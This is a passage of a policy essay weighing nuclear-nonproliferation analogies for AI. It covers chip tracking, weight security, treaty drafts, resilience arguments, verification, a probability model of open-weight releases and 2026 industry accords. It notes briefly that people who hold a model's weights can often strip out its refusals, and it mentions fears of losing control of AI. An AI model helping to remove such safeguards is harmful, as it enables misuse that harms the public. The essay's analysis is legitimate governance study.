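In the first part, compute security, Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, so that governments know where the chips are and can keep them from smugglers. They suggest stricter licensing and features in a chip's firmware, the basic software built into it, that could tie the chip to an approved location. This would address a weakness of present controls, because a chip that reports its position is easier to track than one an inspector has to find among millions.

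The second part is information security, which means guarding model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect weights against terrorists but would not insist on protection against a superpower. That makes sense if the only worry is that someone new will acquire weapons of mass destruction, because a superpower already has them. It is riskier if the superpower's own security is poor, because a model it stole could leak again, and the original owner's precautions could not prevent that.

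The nuclear record suggests that secrets leak even under strong security. In a 2022 study that Hatz reviews, Ord uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against some AI researchers' plan for the leading project to postpone its safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system. Ord expects rivals to be close behind even if the project is as secure as Los Alamos was, which would leave little time for that work.

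The third part is safeguards in and around the model that make it less likely to help with an attack. These depend on information security, since someone who has the weights can often remove the model's refusals. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore draw a red line at publishing the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills. Most open models would still be allowed, but someone would have to test each model's skills, and the rule would have to apply to publishers in every country.

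### Treaties that would bind the leaders

The NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons, but several AI proposals from 2025 would restrict even the leading developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", under which training runs above a set amount of compute would need outside audits, and the auditors could pause work they judged too dangerous.

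*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) treats the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as its strongest precedents because both combine legal duties with inspection. The chemical treaty is the closer model for a pause because it bans chemical weapons for every member, including the great powers.

The most drastic draft is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its preamble states that artificial superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people", and its parties would act to prevent anyone from creating it. The draft resembles the Baruch Plan more than the NPT. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone think the number of developers hardly matters, because one careful company is as dangerous as ten careless ones if none of them knows how to control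 the system.

The Soviet and American governments negotiated START, their 1991 treaty on strategic arms, on and off for nine years. Robichaud says people should not despair if the first AI rules look weak, since the nonproliferation regime took three decades and several shocks to become strong. But AI capabilities spread much faster than the bomb did, and a regime that took 30 years to mature would be regulating models long out of date.

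### Is uranium the wrong comparison?

In June 2025 an AI Frontiers commentary argued that nonproliferation was the wrong framework for AI. AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. No input to AI is as easy to withhold as uranium or plutonium. The value of AI also rises by degrees, whereas a state either has the bomb or does not. The commentary described the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them.

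The objection about general use is strongest against controls on all advanced AI and weaker against the red line of Hendrycks and colleagues, which concerns a single skill. OpenAI has shown that a company can sell a general model while withholding some of its cyber functions. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot do this as easily, because users may be able to train the missing skill back in, so restricting an open model's dangerous use often means restricting its useful ones too.

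The argument that AI capability is a matter of degree suits competition between states better than terrorism, where the ability to help a novice make a pathogen is much more like a threshold. According to the commentary, it is still uncertain whether this risk is real. The commentary also notes that physics graduates make it easier for a country to build a bomb, yet nobody regulates physics degrees as weapons. This comparison is imperfect because AI models, unlike physics graduates, can be downloaded.

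The commentary also acknowledges that superintelligence, if built, could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons. But it treats the idea as too vague and unproven to guide policy now.

Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful without supplying a template. People can take concepts from it, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted the theory of nuclear deterrence, and learn what to avoid from failures such as the Baruch Plan. It can also make ambitious ideas respectable, since governments once seriously discussed putting atomic energy under an international authority. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they do little to support the proposals, because someone could accept them all and still agree with AI Frontiers that chip controls will not hold.

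The commentary suggests the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the law of the sea as alternatives. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before it can be sold in the United States, which is stricter than anything the country requires of AI models. The agency regulates products at home and, unlike nuclear controls, does not try to stop the rest of the world from making them.

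### Buying time or building defences

Toner agrees with advocates of nonproliferation that AI may soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or use engineered pathogens as weapons, that some people will try, and that society is not ready. She rejects their conclusion that the only answer is to indefinitely keep capable models from spreading, arguing that the controls would become more intrusive and less effective as any given ability got cheaper to reproduce.

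She would treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their security, use the best models for defence, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She would lengthen the buffer by having developers keep the newest capabilities private for a while and having researchers forecast dangerous capabilities before any model has them.

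In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put even more weight on defence, which they call resilience. They think nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls would fail at once, and a society relying on them would have few other defences. They had already made resilience their general approach to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, the longer essay that this one defends.

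Their main evidence comes from computer security. Programs that automatically find software flaws have outperformed human experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools became part of ordinary defence. These critics admit that the early internet was less secure than this suggests. For a time, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline.

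Critics also point to earlier attempts to restrict information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on publishing bomb-making instructions online, and Congress later passed a much narrower law. The US government limited the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Officials and courts later undid most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that designs pathogens has a much worse balance of helpful and harmful uses. The encryption case shows that governments can restrict too much, but it doesn't show that restricting such a model would be excessive.

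Biology is also harder to patch than software. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which governments can act on. O'Keefe worries that a capable model could supply the skill by troubleshooting an attacker's work in real time. The buyers of Khan's drawings lacked that kind of help. If models can provide it, screening materials becomes more important because lack of skill is less of an obstacle.

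Resilience is hard to put into practice, as its advocates acknowledge, because it needs many agencies, legislatures, companies and hospitals to act, while an export rule needs only one government department. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American record on resilience "underwhelming". In 2025, Toner thought anyone could already foresee models that would help novices make known pathogens, so the buffer of warning time for that danger had begun. A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan could still name little federal action.

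The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Toner supports "limited, targeted" nonproliferation to gain time, and thinks chip controls are a sensible way to reduce the number of players building the very largest clusters. Kapoor and Narayanan call those controls a modest intervention, and say that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They object to the measures that permanent nonproliferation would require, such as licences for model releases and limits on open weights or even on paid access to models. They ask its supporters to state how far they would go.

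Toner has found that many supporters, when pressed, want only a year or two of delay, and that they worry at least as much about losing control of AI as about terrorists but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. Her argument for adaptation covers only misuse. She doubts that people could adapt to machines more capable than themselves as they have adapted to new tools. She also fears that adaptation will fail if progress is very fast, or if someone finds a way to make already public models much better at hacking.

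### What an agreement could verify

Any agreement among rivals needs a way to catch cheating, and software is easy to hide. According to Hatz's summary, Baker's hope that governments could verify AI agreements as well as nuclear ones depends on focusing on things outsiders can check, mainly chips.

In another study that Hatz reviews, Hickey drew a similar lesson from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. A rule is easier to verify if inspectors can tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. Weapons inspectors can usually tell a missile from a space rocket, but AI chips look the same whatever they are training.

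A simpler check may be possible for the few largest developers. Another AI Frontiers commentary, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that the United States and China could give auditors full access to the major companies without waiting for new technology. That access would expose trade secrets and perhaps military secrets. In a study of nuclear safety cooperation that Hatz also reviews, Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

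Baker's optimism applies best to agreements about large training runs, which are the hardest to hide. An agreement not to publish weights needs less inspection because violations are public, but they are discovered too late. IAEA inspectors who notice missing plutonium may have weeks or months before it is made into a bomb, whereas published weights are already a finished model.

### Are a few cautious leaders enough?

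Suppose that *N* developers are able to build a model with some dangerous skill, and that each publishes one in a given year with probability *p*. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance in a given year, the chance that it happens at least once that year is 65 per cent. The numbers here and below are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *p* for a model that its developer knew to be dangerous.

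| Capable developers | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 96% |

If three of the ten developers are leaders who never publish, and the other seven keep their 10 per cent chance of publishing, the yearly risk falls from 65 to 52 per cent. If all ten are fairly careful, with a 2 per cent chance each, it falls to 18 per cent. Under these assumptions, moderate caution by everyone reduces the risk far more than perfect caution by the leaders alone.

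The number of developers would also grow beyond ten, because training gets cheaper and more companies can reach a given level of ability each year. If three developers can reach that level in the first year, six in the second and twelve in the third, the chance of at least one release within three years is 89 per cent, compared with 61 per cent if the number stayed at three.

The assumption that developers act independently is doubtful, and it greatly affects the result. If each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance (*p*) of releasing a model in a given year, the chance that at least one does so can be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent. It is 10 per cent if they always act together, because a single law or shared norm governs them all, and 100 per cent if exactly one publishes every year, because each wants to be the only supplier of a free model.

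Real developers probably do some of each. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are all subject to the Chinese government, so one decision in Beijing could stop all three. But when the leading companies keep their best models private, customers who want to run a model themselves have to turn to anyone willing to publish one, so the leaders' caution could raise *p* for the followers. Developers may also disagree about how dangerous a model is, in which case the least worried one will decide for everybody whether it gets released.

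Nuclear exporters faced a similar problem of weak links, but each leak did less damage. Many of the sensitive nuclear transfers that Kroenig counted led to no bomb, and Khan's sales to Libya did not give a bomb to Libya or its neighbors Egypt and Algeria. A regime could fail to stop some transfers and still keep the number of nuclear states in single figures, whereas a single failure to stop a model's publication makes the model available to everyone.

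Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders about four months but did not determine whether the skill would spread. A 10 per cent chance looks low for Chinese developers that regularly publish their best models, unless they come to treat some skills as off limits.

Robichaud, who puts his hope in norms, describes in Asterisk how nuclear-weapon-free zones made restraint easier for states. By joining one, a state could show its neighbours that it was not seeking the bomb, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the treaty for their region. AI developers could similarly make a joint promise not to publish models above some tested level of danger. But each country in the zone gained directly from its neighbours' restraint, whereas a company that keeps its model private while its competitors publish theirs may lose business.

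### What 2026 added

In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies began to discuss restraint in public. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

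On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Better controls could make theft or a reckless release less likely at the companies that signed. But Amazon, which published the best American open-weight model two months later, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

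Talks between Washington and Beijing could reach further. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune, and the two sides planned another exchange by November.

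An incident channel can help keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit who has a capability. To limit that, the US and Chinese governments would have to agree on what their companies may not publish. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a roughly similar agreement on nuclear weapons in about three years of negotiation, after both had come to fear a West German bomb. Washington and Beijing do not yet use the same name for the subject, and so far they have agreed only to talk.
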